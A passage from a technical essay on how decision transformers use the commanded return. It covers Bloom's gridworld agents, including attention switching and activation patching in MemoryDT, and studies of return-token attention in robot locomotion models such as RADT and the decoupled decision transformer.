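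Elhage and colleagues describe a similar side effect in one-layer language models. A head that makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because it computes where to attend separately from what to write. Head 1 has the same restriction. The command can change how much the head reads the state token, but not what it writes about balls and goals when it does. If the head has to brake for balls at a command of 0.9, and its weights give the goal a higher code than a ball, other parts of the network have to cancel the braking for the goal.

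### How attention can act as a switch

This explains why an object ahead matters, but not why its effect depends on the commanded return. Bloom says that the circuit needs to activate at higher returns but doesn't derive how it does so, though the architecture suggests an answer.

Head 1's query comes from the state token, which contains nothing about the return at that point. The return token's key is a linear function of the commanded return R, because the embedding is linear in R and so is the map from embedding to key. For a fixed view and time step, the return token's score is therefore a straight line in R, while the state token's score is constant. The difference between the two scores is also a straight line, aR + b. Applying the softmax to two scores gives

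attention to the return token = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aR + b)))

This is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. It crosses one half where R = −b/a, and a larger a, positive or negative, makes it steeper. Here is what it gives with the invented values a = −6 and b = 1.5:

| Commanded return | aR + b | Attention to the return token | Attention to the state token |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7.5 | more than 0.99 | less than 0.01 |
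| 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | −3.9 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The table illustrates what the architecture allows, and its values were not measured from Bloom's agent. The halfway point is 0.25 because Bloom reports in one place that obstacle avoidance begins at a command of about 0.2 to 0.3, so the table's agreement with that report is not evidence that the agent works this way.

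With an obstacle ahead, the OV figure of −4.85 implies that this head would lower the forward logit by about 0.9 at a command of 0 and about 4.8 at a command of 0.9. Nearly all of that reduction would come from attention to the state token. Even if the OV circuit left the return token's own forward contribution unchanged, full attention to that token at a command of 0.9 would contribute only 1.02. At a command of 0, there would be no such contribution to lose, because the return's part of the token is zero.

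Bloom's weights also allow a rough estimate of a. The QK weights multiply the return embedding, so an object's effect on the return token's score scales with R and changes sign when R does. An obstacle ahead contributes −1.90 to a. It therefore moves attention towards the state token and its brake when the command is positive, and towards the return token when the command is −1. This fits an agent that avoids balls when told to succeed and walks into them when told to fail. If a were −1.90 and b were 0, the return token would receive 87% of the attention at a command of −1 and 15% at a command of 0.9.

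This reading assumes that Bloom plotted the weights for a return of 1 and that nothing rescales the scores afterwards. Transformers usually divide the scores by the square root of the head's width before applying the softmax. If each head is 64 dimensions wide, half the width of this agent's residual stream, and the plotted weights leave out that step, the tile contributes only −0.24 to a. Attention to the return token would then move only from 56% to 45%, which could not produce the change in behaviour by itself. The other 48 tiles also contribute to a, and the view affects the state token's score as well, so the real values of a and b could be quite different. The simplest test would be to place the agent in front of a ball and record Head 1's attention as the command varies.

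Even with the invented value of −6 for a, attention to the return token falls fairly gradually, from 88% to 12% over about two thirds of a unit of return. For the same fall to happen between commands of 0.2 and 0.3, a would have to be about −40. If the agent's behaviour does change that suddenly, the sharpness probably comes from later steps, such as the softmax over actions or an MLP that responds only once Head 1's signal passes some level.

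The switching point can also change during an episode. The network adds an embedding of the current time step to both tokens, which can change b, and can also change a through the query. Bloom found that the time embedding's projection onto forward over right rises slightly during the episode, but couldn't tell whether the rise was meaningful. A different view also changes a and b, so an agent that starts avoiding a ball at a command of 0.1 in one position might start at 0.4 in another. This may partly explain why Bloom gives the point where avoidance begins as both 0 and 0.2 to 0.3.

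### Evidence for the circuit

The ablations are the strongest evidence because changing the network had a large effect on its behaviour. The ablations and the weights support the same role for Head 1, though the two methods could easily have given different results. The link between the commanded return and Head 1's attention is less certain because it depends on interpreting a few large weights for a single tile, out of 147 numbers that describe the view.

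Bloom presents the analysis as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. Bloom worked largely by playing the game in an interactive app and watching the contributions change, then chose a few scenes to publish. This method is good for forming hypotheses but can miss exceptions, and Bloom doesn't report how often each ablation changed the agent's action over a large sample of positions. Bloom shared the app partly so others could look for counterexamples.

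A stronger test would use activation patching, which Bloom lists as future work. One could place the agent in front of a ball, run it at commands of −1 and 0.9, and copy Head 1's output from the −1 run into the 0.9 run. If the agent then walked into the ball, Head 1 would be carrying the information that distinguishes the two commands.

A method from Elhage and colleagues could separate the two ways Head 1 might use the return. They record a model's attention pattern in one run and hold it fixed in another. If Head 1's attention were fixed at its values from the −1 run, raising the command to 0.9 could affect the head's output only through what it copies from the return token. If the agent still avoided the ball, the avoidance wouldn't depend on the change in Head 1's attention.

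Bloom's project documentation also describes a plan for causal scrubbing, a test in which researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if their explanation is right, then check whether the behaviour stays the same. In May 2023, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* still listed this test as something that would add rigour. By then Bloom had moved on to a different task and a larger network.

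This agent may not be typical. Bloom adjusted the training settings to get a network that was easy to interpret, and saw signs that it played well long before its weights made sense. Another agent could play equally well with a much messier mechanism. One commenter was surprised by how neatly the behaviours separated into components. Bloom had not expected this either, and saw no strong reason to expect it in larger models, especially ones with a longer context.

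The numerical encoding is another reason for doubt, because it clearly influenced what the network learned. A one-hot encoding, which gives each type of object its own yes-or-no input, would let the network learn separate weights for balls and goals. Bloom later got mostly similar results with a cleaner encoding, which makes it less likely that the whole circuit is a product of the codes. But Bloom doesn't say which results carried over, and the weights for the tile ahead can't have stayed the same, because the inputs they multiplied no longer existed.

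## A memory-task agent that goes to the wrong object when told to earn nothing

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (Bloom, May 2023) introduced a larger decision transformer called MemoryDT. Unlike the obstacle-avoiding agent, MemoryDT has to remember an object it saw several steps earlier. It goes to the matching object when the commanded return is about 0.9, and to the other object when the commanded return is 0.

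### The turn at the end of the corridor

In the MiniGrid task that MemoryDT plays, the agent starts in a small room containing an object, then walks down a narrow hallway to a split with an object at each end. According to Farama Foundation's *Memory*, the reward for reaching the object that matches the one in the room follows the same formula as in the obstacle task, so faster successes earn more. Reaching the other object ends the episode with a reward of 0, and the agent also earns 0 if it runs out of time.

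The first object, called the instruction, is a key or a ball. The two objects at the split, called the targets, are always one key and one ball, in either order. This gives four versions of the task. The best route takes four steps forward, a turn and one more step forward. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023) gives the highest possible return as 0.892, the formula's value for six steps under a 50-step limit.

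| Instruction | Target on the left | Target on the right | Turn that fits a return of 0.892 | Turn towards the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | Ball | left | right |
| Key | Ball | Key | right | left |
| Ball | Key | Ball | right | left |
| Ball | Ball | Key | left | right |

The correct turn depends on the combination of the instruction and the layout of the targets, and neither favours a turn on its own. This makes it an XOR ("exclusive or") problem. A network can't solve it by adding separate contributions from the instruction and the layout, because the turn each one should favour depends on the other.

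The commanded return adds a third factor of the same kind, since a command of 0 reverses all four answers. Each command requires two left turns and two right turns across the four versions, so the return alone doesn't determine which way to turn. In the obstacle agent, the return embedding pointed towards stepping forward, and Bloom could measure that directly. Measuring whether it points left or right here would probably reveal little, because the return has to change how the network uses the other two factors.

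### Two kinds of demonstration

To make the training data, Bloom first trained a separate agent with PPO until it reliably solved the task. This agent was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Bloom then recorded 24,000 episodes of its play, sampling actions at temperature 1 in a third of them and at temperature 5 in the rest. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher temperature makes the choice of action more random.

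For example, suppose the best of the seven available actions has a logit 5 points above each of the others. At temperature 1 the agent chooses it 96% of the time, but at temperature 5 the gap shrinks to 1 point and the agent chooses it only 31% of the time. In the noisier episodes, MemoryDT saw unusual situations and sometimes how to recover from them. These episodes also included many useless actions, such as trying to drop an object. The PPO agent had learned to take some of these because its training rewarded varied behaviour and they barely reduced its reward.

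MemoryDT has three layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP, and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Its context covers nine timesteps, or 26 tokens, because the input leaves out the last action, which the network has to predict. Each observation is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is a key at a particular position in view. This encoding avoids the obstacle agent's problem of treating object codes as quantities.

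If the agent follows the best route, it sees the instruction only in its first observation. It reaches the split after four steps, so the first observation is in the fifth of the nine slots and the latest is in the ninth. The first four slots contain blank observations, but their return tokens are still set to the commanded return. All nine return tokens are the same because no reward arrives before the end of the episode.

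### Behaviour at 0.90 and at 0

When told to earn a return of 0.90, MemoryDT walks to the end of the corridor, turns towards the matching object and steps forward, with high confidence in each action. When told to earn 0, it follows the same route but turns the other way. Like the obstacle agent, it distinguishes success from failure but has not learned how the return depends on the number of steps.

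An agent told to earn 0 could also waste time until the episode ended, and the formula for an ideal model helps explain why it walks to the wrong object instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that the recorded agents turned towards the correct object at the split 70% of the time, and that they earned 0 in 10% of those episodes and in 90% of the episodes with a wrong turn. Episodes with a wrong turn and a return of 0 would then make up 27% of all episodes (0.3 × 0.9), compared with 7% for those with a correct turn and a return of 0 (0.7 × 0.1). An ideal model told to earn 0 would therefore make the wrong turn 79% of the time (27/34), only because wrong turns are common in the recorded failures.

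Bloom's app displays the network's preferences while the user chooses the actions, so Bloom could also see what the agent prefers when it is off its usual route. After the user has turned it towards either target, the agent generally prefers to go forward, even if it would have turned the other way by itself. The commanded return therefore seems to matter mostly at the split. If the user commands a return of 0 and turns the agent towards the correct object, the agent will tend to walk into it and earn the reward anyway.

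The agent is also less certain at 0 than at 0.90. At 0 it spreads its probability over more actions, including useless ones such as "drop" and "done", which it never gives noticeable probability at 0.90. Bloom first says this is generally true at 0, but a later summary limits it to situations off the usual route.

### The return is also evidence about who is acting

A return of 0 is more common in the noisy episodes, so the command carries information about the demonstrator as well as the outcome. Bloom calls this an imperfect leak of information, because the noisy agent sometimes succeeds.

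Suppose that the temperature-1 agent succeeds 95% of the time and the temperature-5 agent 40%. Bloom doesn't report the real rates. The chance that an episode came from the noisier temperature-5 agent is two thirds before the return is known, 96% if the episode earned 0, and 46% if it succeeded. An accurate model should therefore assign a higher probability to erratic actions when the command is 0, even where those actions do nothing to cause failure.

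The agent's earlier steps are also evidence about the demonstrator. Using the per-step rates of 96% and 31% from the temperature example, the temperature-1 agent would take four perfect steps in a row about 85% of the time, and the temperature-5 agent about 1% of the time. After four perfect steps and a command of 0, the chance that the demonstrator is the noisy one falls from 96% to about 21%. This calculation assumes that the steps and the return are independent given the demonstrator, which is only roughly right. An ideal model could therefore be fairly confident on the usual route even at a command of 0, and become much less certain after one strange move.

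This would account for Bloom's later summary. Bloom also says that MemoryDT starts imitating the noisier agent when pushed off the best route, which would mean it infers the demonstrator from the moves as well as the supplied return. But the evidence is only behavioural. Nobody has shown that MemoryDT contains an estimate of which demonstrator it is imitating, and it might just have learned that unusual actions follow unusual positions.

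### The agent that looks back

MemoryDT departs from its usual route in one of the four versions, where the instruction is a key, the key is on the left and the ball is on the right. At a command of about 0.9, neither a left nor a right turn seems clearly more probable. If the user always takes the model's most probable action, it turns right twice, which brings the instruction back into view. It then turns right again to face the key and collects the reward.

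Three right turns have the same effect as one left turn but take two more steps, which lowers the return only from 0.892 to 0.856 under a 50-step limit. At a command of 0, the agent turns right with probability 0.88 and heads for the ball. Bloom takes this as a sign that the network can distinguish the losing turn, even though it seems uncertain at a command of 0.9.

That seems right, but the uncertainty at 0.9 may come from variation in the PPO agent's recorded episodes rather than from difficulty remembering the instruction. If the agent sometimes turned left immediately and sometimes looked back first, its successful episodes would contain both left and right turns at this point, and a model that predicted them accurately would give both a substantial probability. Counting the turns in those episodes would test this, but Bloom's post doesn't include such a count.

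The look-back also makes a single action a poor measure of success. The same right turn can start a successful route at a command of 0.9 and lead to the wrong object at a command of 0. The agent's actions under the two commands differ only at the next step, when it either turns again or moves forward.

### What changes inside when the command is 0

Bloom published one example of how the command changes attention in a first-layer head. When the commanded return is 0.90, the observation and action tokens attend to the first observation and not to the return tokens. When it is 0, the observation tokens still attend to the first observation, but all the later action and return tokens attend to the return token in the seventh slot.

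This is a large change, but its effect on the action is unclear. The latest observation token, which determines the action, still attends to the first observation in this head. Information that other tokens get from the seventh slot can affect the action only if a later layer carries it to the latest observation token. The seventh return token also has the same value as every other return token, so attending to it provides no new information about the command.

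A single slot might stand out because of how the network represents returns. As in the obstacle agent, the return's part of the token disappears at a command of 0. If MemoryDT also adds a time embedding to each token, that embedding makes up most of what is left. Layer normalisation, which MemoryDT uses, would scale it up, making the differences between slots much larger in the head's input. Bloom mentioned having theories about the attention change but left them for a later post, and the October study doesn't discuss them.

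### Patching the instruction and the return

Bloom also tried activation patching at the split, in the version of the task where the agent looks back. One experiment changed the instruction from a key to a ball, and another changed the commanded return. Bloom measured the left logit minus the right logit, so a negative number means the agent favours turning right.

The returns that Bloom gives for these runs conflict with the behaviour described earlier in the same post:

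| Run | Left minus right | Return given by Bloom | Return that fits the described behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, instruction is a key | −0.066 | 0 | about 0.9 |
| Instruction changed to a ball | −8.275 | 0 | about 0.9 |
| Return changed, instruction is a key | −5.096 | 0.90 | 0 |

The original run's logit difference of −0.066 means that left and right are almost equally likely, which fits Bloom's description of the model as unsure in that run. But Bloom also reports that the agent is unsure only when return-to-go is near 0.9. At a return-to-go of 0, it turns right 88% of the time, which leaves at most 12% for left, so the difference should be −2 or lower.

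The second run has the same problem. When the instruction is a ball and the ball is on the right, turning right is correct. Bloom calls the agent's strong preference for right a failure caused by a command of 0, but that preference would be a success at 0.9 and is the opposite of what the agent should do at 0.

Swapping the two return labels makes all three runs fit. The third run would then be at a return of 0, where −5.096 makes right about 160 times as likely as left. That is compatible with a 0.88 probability of turning right if most of the other 12% goes to useless actions, as would be typical of this agent at 0. The labels are therefore probably swapped, but only rerunning the model could confirm it.

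Patching the instruction showed clearly that information from the first observation moves almost immediately to the latest one. Patching the return was harder to interpret. The clearest effect came from the MLP in layer 1, which is the middle layer because Bloom counts from zero. Patching its output restored 0.87 of the difference between the runs, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration of the original logit difference. That corresponds to moving the logit difference from −5.096 to about −0.72, which reduces the odds of right over left from about 160 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

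The MLP in the last layer restored nothing, which Bloom found strange and thought might be a mistake. The result could be correct, because the residual stream can carry the middle MLP's output to the logits whether or not the last MLP responds to it. The attention heads in the last layer could also pass it on.

A more serious limitation is that this experiment used the only one of the four versions in which the command doesn't simply reverse the turn. The runs compare an agent that may be about to look back with one heading for the wrong object. The middle MLP could be important for that difference but much less important in the other three versions, where the agent has to change from a confident left to a confident right or the reverse. The return could plausibly interact with the remembered object in the middle MLP, but Bloom's result doesn't establish that it does.

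### Why nine copies of the return complicate the search

Bloom changed the instruction by editing one observation, so the inputs to the two runs differed in only one token. Changing the return required editing all nine return tokens, because a sequence with eight tokens at 0.9 and one at 0 would be unlike anything in the training data.

When all nine return tokens change, the runs' inputs differ in nine places. Information about the change can reach the latest observation directly from any return token, or through an earlier observation or action. Restoring one return token may have very little effect because the other eight still carry the new command. Patching a later point, where the signals have combined, can have a large effect without revealing how they got there. The middle MLP's score of 0.87 is probably a result of this kind, and Bloom suspected that the signals were somehow being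 collected before that MLP.

Editing more return tokens can have a much larger effect, as an experiment with film ratings shows. *Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob* (Wang, 2026) studied a decision transformer that predicts the genre of the next film in a user's history from the previous 20 interactions. Raising all 20 return tokens from a low target to a high one increased the share of predictions for crime films by 23.6 percentage points, while raising only the latest token increased it by 1.8 points. On a second dataset, of anime ratings, neither edit had a noticeable effect.

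Editing only one token leaves 19 others that contradict it. Editing all 20 removes the contradiction but creates a history that no user had, and Wang points out that the experiment can't separate these two explanations. This is less of a problem for MemoryDT because identical returns are normal in its task. Changing all nine tokens is therefore a natural way to test its behaviour, though it makes the internal path hard to follow.

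The copies also add no information. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that a decision transformer needs only its latest return token. Two successive returns-to-go differ by the reward received between them, so the earlier tokens add only a record of past rewards, which under the standard assumptions doesn't help in choosing the next action. In MemoryDT's task, every reward before the end is 0, so that record contains only zeros.

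Their alternative design gives the transformer only observations and actions, then uses the latest return to rescale and shift the vector from which it predicts the action. It outperformed the original design on simulated locomotion tasks. A memory agent built this way would be easier to analyse because the return would enter at one known point. But it would probably solve the problem differently from MemoryDT, whose return tokens are available to every layer. A trained network can also still attend to earlier tokens that are redundant in theory, as the attention to the seventh slot shows.

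### A direction for the remembered object

In October 2023, Bloom and Bailey studied how MemoryDT represents the instruction, a question they could answer more fully. The network has a separate learned vector for each fact about the view, such as "key at column 2, row 6", and adds up the vectors for all the facts that are true. This scheme does not itself indicate that a key seen from the starting square and a key seen while looking back are the same instruction.

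The learned vectors reflected this connection anyway. Vectors for keys pointed in similar directions across several positions where the agent can see the instruction, and vectors for a key and a ball at the same position often pointed in nearly opposite directions. Bloom and Bailey selected the vectors for these positions and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They called the first direction the instruction feature. It explained about 60% of the variation and separated keys from balls at every selected position.

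To test whether the network used this direction or whether it was only a pattern in the embeddings, Bloom and Bailey added decoy objects to the first observation. A real key instruction contributes roughly one unit in the key direction. A decoy ball at another instruction position should cancel that contribution, and two should leave about one unit in the ball direction, as if the instruction had been a ball.

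They then let the agent walk to the split and compared its left and right logits, in all four versions of the task and at commands of 0 and 0.892. On a scale where 0 is the original logit difference and 1 is the difference after swapping the instruction itself, two decoys mostly scored between 0.80 and 0.90, with a maximum of 0.92. The scores probably fell short of 1 because, as Bloom and Bailey found, two decoys changed the feature less than a real swap did.

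Single decoys were less predictable. If equal decoys simply added together, each should have scored about 0.5. That was true in roughly half the cases, but in others one decoy did almost nothing. In one version, at a command of 0, a decoy key scored 0.43 at one position and 0.03 at another. Unequal decoy strength, a nonlinear response later in the network, or both could explain the difference.

Bloom and Bailey also changed the feature's value directly, without adding any objects, and got curves of logit difference against feature value that closely resembled those from the decoys. They conclude that the feature entirely explains why the decoys work. The match makes that likely, but it doesn't rule out a small contribution from other parts of the decoys' vectors. The decoys also worked on a variant of MemoryDT trained on the same data, in some cases better than on the original.

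### The same feature leads to opposite turns

With a ball on the left and a key on the right, changing the instruction feature from key to ball moves the agent's preference from right to left at a return command of 0.892, but from left to right at a command of 0. The feature therefore doesn't stand for a turn direction. The first observation is identical under both commands, so the later layers must combine the feature with the return and the layout to choose the turn.

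The relation between the feature and the logits also varied. In one case with a commanded return of 0.892, the logit difference followed an S-shaped curve as the feature changed, while in another with a commanded return of 0, it was closer to a straight line. Bloom and Bailey suggest that the agent may use different mechanisms in different cases. If so, there may be no single component that reverses the turn when the command is 0, which would make a circuit for the return harder to find.

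The reversal also has an exception. When the targets are in the order "Key-Ball" and the command is 0.892, changing the sign of the instruction feature doesn't change which turn the agent prefers. Bloom and Bailey report this as evidence that MemoryDT doesn't fully implement XOR, and leave finding the cause to future work.

The look-back behaviour probably explains this. If "Key-Ball" means that the key is on the left, this is the layout in which the agent looks back. The agent should turn right when the instruction is a ball, because the ball is there, but it often also turns right when the instruction is a key, as the first of its three turns. Right can therefore be the preferred first action for both instructions even if the agent reaches the correct object each time. Following the agent to the end of the episode would show whether it fails to use the instruction in this layout or only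 uses it later.

### Unpublished results on ranges of return

Bloom and Bailey mention unpublished results suggesting that MemoryDT can detect discrete ranges of return, but they give no figures and don't say which ranges or which components are involved. Such detectors would fit the data, because no episode can earn a return between 0 and 0.1, and the network mainly has to separate failures from successes. They would also fit how poorly MemoryDT tracks the effect of speed on return. But a network could produce the same behaviour with a steadily rising signal and a sharp response at the end, so confirming the claim would require measurements from inside the network.

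Neither Bloom nor Bailey seems to have since published those measurements or a full account of how MemoryDT uses the return. In an undated progress update on Manifund, a platform for funding research, Bloom reports several negative results from trying to find circuits before the October post, partly because the network distributes its processing over many components. Bloom then moved to sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a network's activations into many separate features, and applied them to language models. In *Research*, Bailey lists the October post as the only project on decision transformers. *DT Circuits*, a later open-source toolkit, includes automated circuit discovery and interactive ablation for models of this kind, so repeating the search would now take much less work.

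## How much attention decision transformers pay to the return token in simulated locomotion

Both of Bloom's gridworld agents behave differently when the command changes. But most research on decision transformers uses simulated robots, where several groups have found models that barely respond to the commanded return. One proposed explanation is that these models give too little attention to their return tokens. Attention weights are easy to measure, but a small weight doesn't necessarily mean a small effect on the action.

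The robots run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, HalfCheetah and Walker have two, and Ant has four. They earn reward at every timestep, mostly for moving forward. The recorded episodes come from D4RL, a public collection with several datasets per robot. "Medium" data come from a single half-trained agent, "medium-replay" data come from the training history of such an agent, and "medium-expert" data come in equal parts from a medium agent and an expert.

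### An ant robot that overshoots every target

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, trained a decision transformer on the ant-medium-replay data and ran 100 episodes at each of several target returns. The return-to-go would end at zero if the robot earned exactly its target. For every target, the return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line and finished far below zero. The robot kept earning reward at about the same rate after reaching its target, and its total return was roughly the same for all targets.

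Tanaka and colleagues then examined how the latest state token distributes its attention in the first attention layer. Averaged over an episode, most of the attention went to state tokens and very little to return tokens. They propose this imbalance as the cause. Attention weights sum to one, so the more weight the states receive, the less of the return command reaches the vector that determines the action.

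In an appendix, they explain flat responses like this one differently, saying that the models overfit to the targets where the data are concentrated. Both explanations could be true, but only the first implies that more attention to the return would help.

### Which tokens read the return

Other measurements seem to conflict with this and make the return look fairly important. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Trajectory is Worth Three Sentences*, added up the attention in the last layer of a decision transformer trained on Hopper's medium-expert data. Attention between states made up 26% of the total, between states and actions 23%, between returns and states 20%, and between returns and actions 17%.

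But each mixed pair combines two directions, such as states reading returns and returns reading states. A notebook in *Official-codebase-for-Decision-Transducer*, the code released with the paper, separates them. Rescaled so that each row adds up to 100%, its figures are:

| Token doing the reading | Attention to returns | Attention to states | Attention to actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 11% | 53% | 36% |
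| State | 6% | 78% | 16% |
| Action | 16% | 53% | 31% |

Nearly all of the attention between returns and states is from return tokens to state tokens. In the last layer, this can't affect the action, because the network predicts the action from the state token and no later layer can pass the information to it. Only the state tokens' attention matters in that layer, and 6% of it goes to return tokens, compared with slightly more than a third if it were spread evenly. The two studies therefore agree, though they used different robots and different layers.

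### Giving the return its own route

Tanaka and colleagues designed RADT, a network in which states and actions can't draw attention away from the return. It removes the returns from the main sequence, so that states and actions attend only to each other, and reintroduces the returns through two added components.

The first is an extra attention step in which each state or action token can read only return tokens. All the attention in this step goes to returns, whatever the network learns. The step produces a vector z, which the network adds to the token's own vector x:

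new x = x + (1 + λ) × z

The network computes λ, a separate factor for each dimension, from x and z. The second part uses no attention. Two small networks take the return from the same time step and compute a scale γ and a shift β:

new x = (1 + γ) × normalised x + β

With this formula the return can amplify or suppress parts of the state's vector as well as add to it.

To test the design, Tanaka and colleagues chose seven evenly spaced target returns for each dataset, leaving out the top and bottom 5% of recorded returns. They measured the gap between target and achieved return on a scale from 0 for the lowest target to 100 for the highest. The average gap fell from 23.2 to 3.5 on ant-medium-replay, by 44.6% across twelve robot datasets, and by 65.5% across four Atari games. The paper's introduction gives 54.9% and 34.4% instead, which look like the share of the gap that remained. Most of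 the Atari improvement came from Qbert, where the original model's results varied greatly between training runs.

On HalfCheetah's medium data, the gap hardly changed, falling from 36.9 to 36.3. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the extremely uneven distribution of returns in that dataset. RADT's extra attention step still attends only to returns on this data, so too little attention to returns can't explain the failure.

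A later test by Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, was less favourable to RADT. Over nine datasets, they measured an average error of 21.39 for the original decision transformer and 18.58 for RADT. RADT did better on eight of the datasets but much worse on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, where its error was 50.15 against the original's 30.93. Tanaka and colleagues had found RADT clearly better on that dataset, with an error of 1.8 against 7.2. The two tests differ in ways that could affect the results, since Yang and Zhang included the extreme targets and used a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight.

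### More attention alone helps only a little

RADT changes several things at once, but Tanaka and colleagues also tested its parts separately on the medium-replay data. The table gives each version's error as a fraction of the original model's:

| Version | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attention to returns, simply added | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Extra attention to returns, with λ | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
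| Scale and shift only | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Full RADT | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The first row is the most direct test of the proposed cause. Forcing the network to attend to returns reduced the error by only 1% to 26%, while the scale-and-shift version, which has no attention to return tokens, reduced it by 41% to 81%. On these tasks, how the network combines the return with the state seems to matter more than how much attention the return gets. The evidence is limited to three training runs per version, and on Atari the attention version with λ did at least as well as scale and shift.

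Yang and Zhang's method also counts against a purely architectural explanation. They kept the return tokens in the transformer and changed the training. They added a loss term that penalizes the model when a higher return command leads to an action that a separate network, trained to estimate future reward, rates as worse. The full method, which also adds a small convolution layer, had an average error of 9.01. Without that layer, the network is a standard decision transformer, and its average error was about 12.8, compared with 21.39 under ordinary training. Standard attention can therefore convey the return command much better than it usually does. Attention to the return tokens may have risen during this training, but Yang and Zhang don't report whether it did.

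### Why the older return tokens may be redundant

Wang, Liu and colleagues, whose proposal to keep only the latest return was mentioned with MemoryDT, see a different problem. They think there are too many return tokens. The older ones add only a record of past rewards, which can help only if those rewards carry information about the present situation.

In the standard theory of partly observed environments, an agent keeps a belief state, a probability for each state the environment might be in, and updates it from its observations and actions. Rewards don't appear in the update formula. The belief state contains everything from the past that matters for choosing the best action, so older returns are redundant.

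This assumes that rewards reveal nothing about the hidden state beyond what the observations show. Wang, Liu and colleagues accept that older returns can help when rewards do reveal more, and that returns might make training easier when two states look alike but bring very different rewards. Computing the belief state can also require the whole history, whereas a decision transformer sees only the last few steps.

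The theory is about choosing the best action, but a decision transformer learns to predict what the recorded agent did. If the data come from several agents, past rewards could help identify which one was acting. For these robots, past rewards probably add little information, because they depend mostly on speed and effort, which the model can already infer from the observations and actions.

### Replacing the return tokens

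The Decoupled Decision Transformer of Wang, Liu and colleagues has no return tokens, which shortens the sequence by a third. It uses the latest return in adaptive layer normalisation, as in the second part of RADT, but only once, just before predicting the action. A single linear layer computes the scale and shift, so with a fixed history, raising the commanded return moves the resulting vector along a straight line. Any sudden change in behaviour has to come from the small network that turns this vector into an action.

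The new design raised the average score over nine robot datasets from 75.0 to 82.6, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is an expert. Almost half of the gain came from Hopper's medium dataset, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. The new design and the original scored the same on the puzzle game 2048.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also kept the original design but blocked attention to all return tokens except the latest. This removes the redundant information without changing how the return enters the model, and the average score was 75.3, almost the same as before. They conclude that masking isn't enough without a better way of using the latest return. But the result also weakens their claim that redundant tokens harm performance. Most of the gain must come from something else, such as the scale and shift or the shorter sequence. Testing a model with all the return tokens plus the scale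 and shift would help separate these effects.

The scores also measure how much reward the robot earned, not how closely it followed different commands. Very different designs improve performance on Hopper's medium data. RADT scored 93.7. *Decision ConvFormer* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that replaces attention with fixed filters over neighbouring tokens, and it scored 92.5. The original model evidently does poorly on this dataset, but the improvements don't show that its handling of the return is the reason.

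### How a small weight can have a large effect

If only the latest return matters, a model could follow the return command perfectly while giving return tokens little attention in total. With 20 time steps of context, the last state token can attend to 59 tokens, so an even share is 1.7% per token. The published figures don't show how the 6% measured in Hopper is divided among the return tokens, but if all of it went to the latest one, that token would get more than three times its even share.

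A token's contribution also depends on the vector the head writes when it reads that token. Suppose return tokens get 6% of the attention, and changing the commanded return shifts what the head would write at full attention by 50 units in the direction of some action. The head's output then moves by 3 units in that direction. If the attention weights stay fixed, the states contribute nothing to this difference, even if they get the other 94% of the attention, because they are the same under both commands.

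The attention weights can also depend on the command. In Bloom's obstacle-avoiding agent, a high command may take effect partly by moving Head 1's attention away from the return token. In MemoryDT, too, one head's attention to a return token depends on the command.

As in MemoryDT, the command can also reach the latest state token through earlier tokens. In the Hopper model's last layer, action tokens place 16% of their attention on return tokens, and state tokens place 16% of theirs on action tokens. According to the code's documentation, averaging over all layers leads to much the same conclusion, so the command could plausibly travel through action tokens. These routes can start at older return tokens, which also carry the command.

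Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, estimated how much information the activations at each position contain about the recorded action. In a model trained first on language and then on Hopper's medium data, return positions consistently had more of this information than other positions. In the usual kind of model, without language training, this wasn't always so. Takagi used a single training run. The information also need not come from the commanded return, because return positions can attend to earlier states and actions, which received most of their attention in the Hopper model above.

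### Evidence from removing the return

Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring the return's effect directly. When they set the returns to zero at test time, decision transformers trained on Hopper's medium data performed only slightly worse, while their own model's performance fell by more than 40%. This supports the view that the original decision transformer makes little use of the return on that dataset.

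Zero is an awkward replacement, though, because it is also a target return. If the model's behavior depended closely on the target, setting it to zero should make performance much worse. The small drop therefore shows that the dependence is weak, but not whether low attention is the reason. Kim and colleagues also cite Lawson and Qureshi's finding that replacing a decision transformer's attention parameters with ones learned on a different robot barely lowers its performance. If attention patterns matter that little to performance in general, they are a poor guide to what the model relies on.

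Low attention might even result from the return's weak influence. A single action usually changes a robot's total return very little, and the last 20 steps already show how fast it is running. The return may then add little to the prediction of the next action, so training would do little to increase attention to it. This would fit HalfCheetah's medium data, where even RADT failed. It can't fully explain the Ant results, because RADT learned to follow the command from the same recorded episodes, which must therefore contain a usable signal that the original model missed.

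### Experiments that would settle the question

The commanded return has little influence on the return the ant robot achieves. To test whether attention is the cause, one could hold the history of states and actions fixed, change all the return tokens together, and measure how much the predicted action changes. This removes the effect of the robot's later behaviour. Repeating the test with only the latest return token changed would show whether the older ones matter.

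The next step would be to increase the attention weight on the return tokens in the trained model, reduce the other weights to compensate, and change the command again. If the action then followed the command, the low weight had been limiting the command's effect. If the action still barely changed, the head probably outputs too little information about the return, or later layers don't use it. This second result would be less conclusive because the altered weights might push the network outside its normal range.

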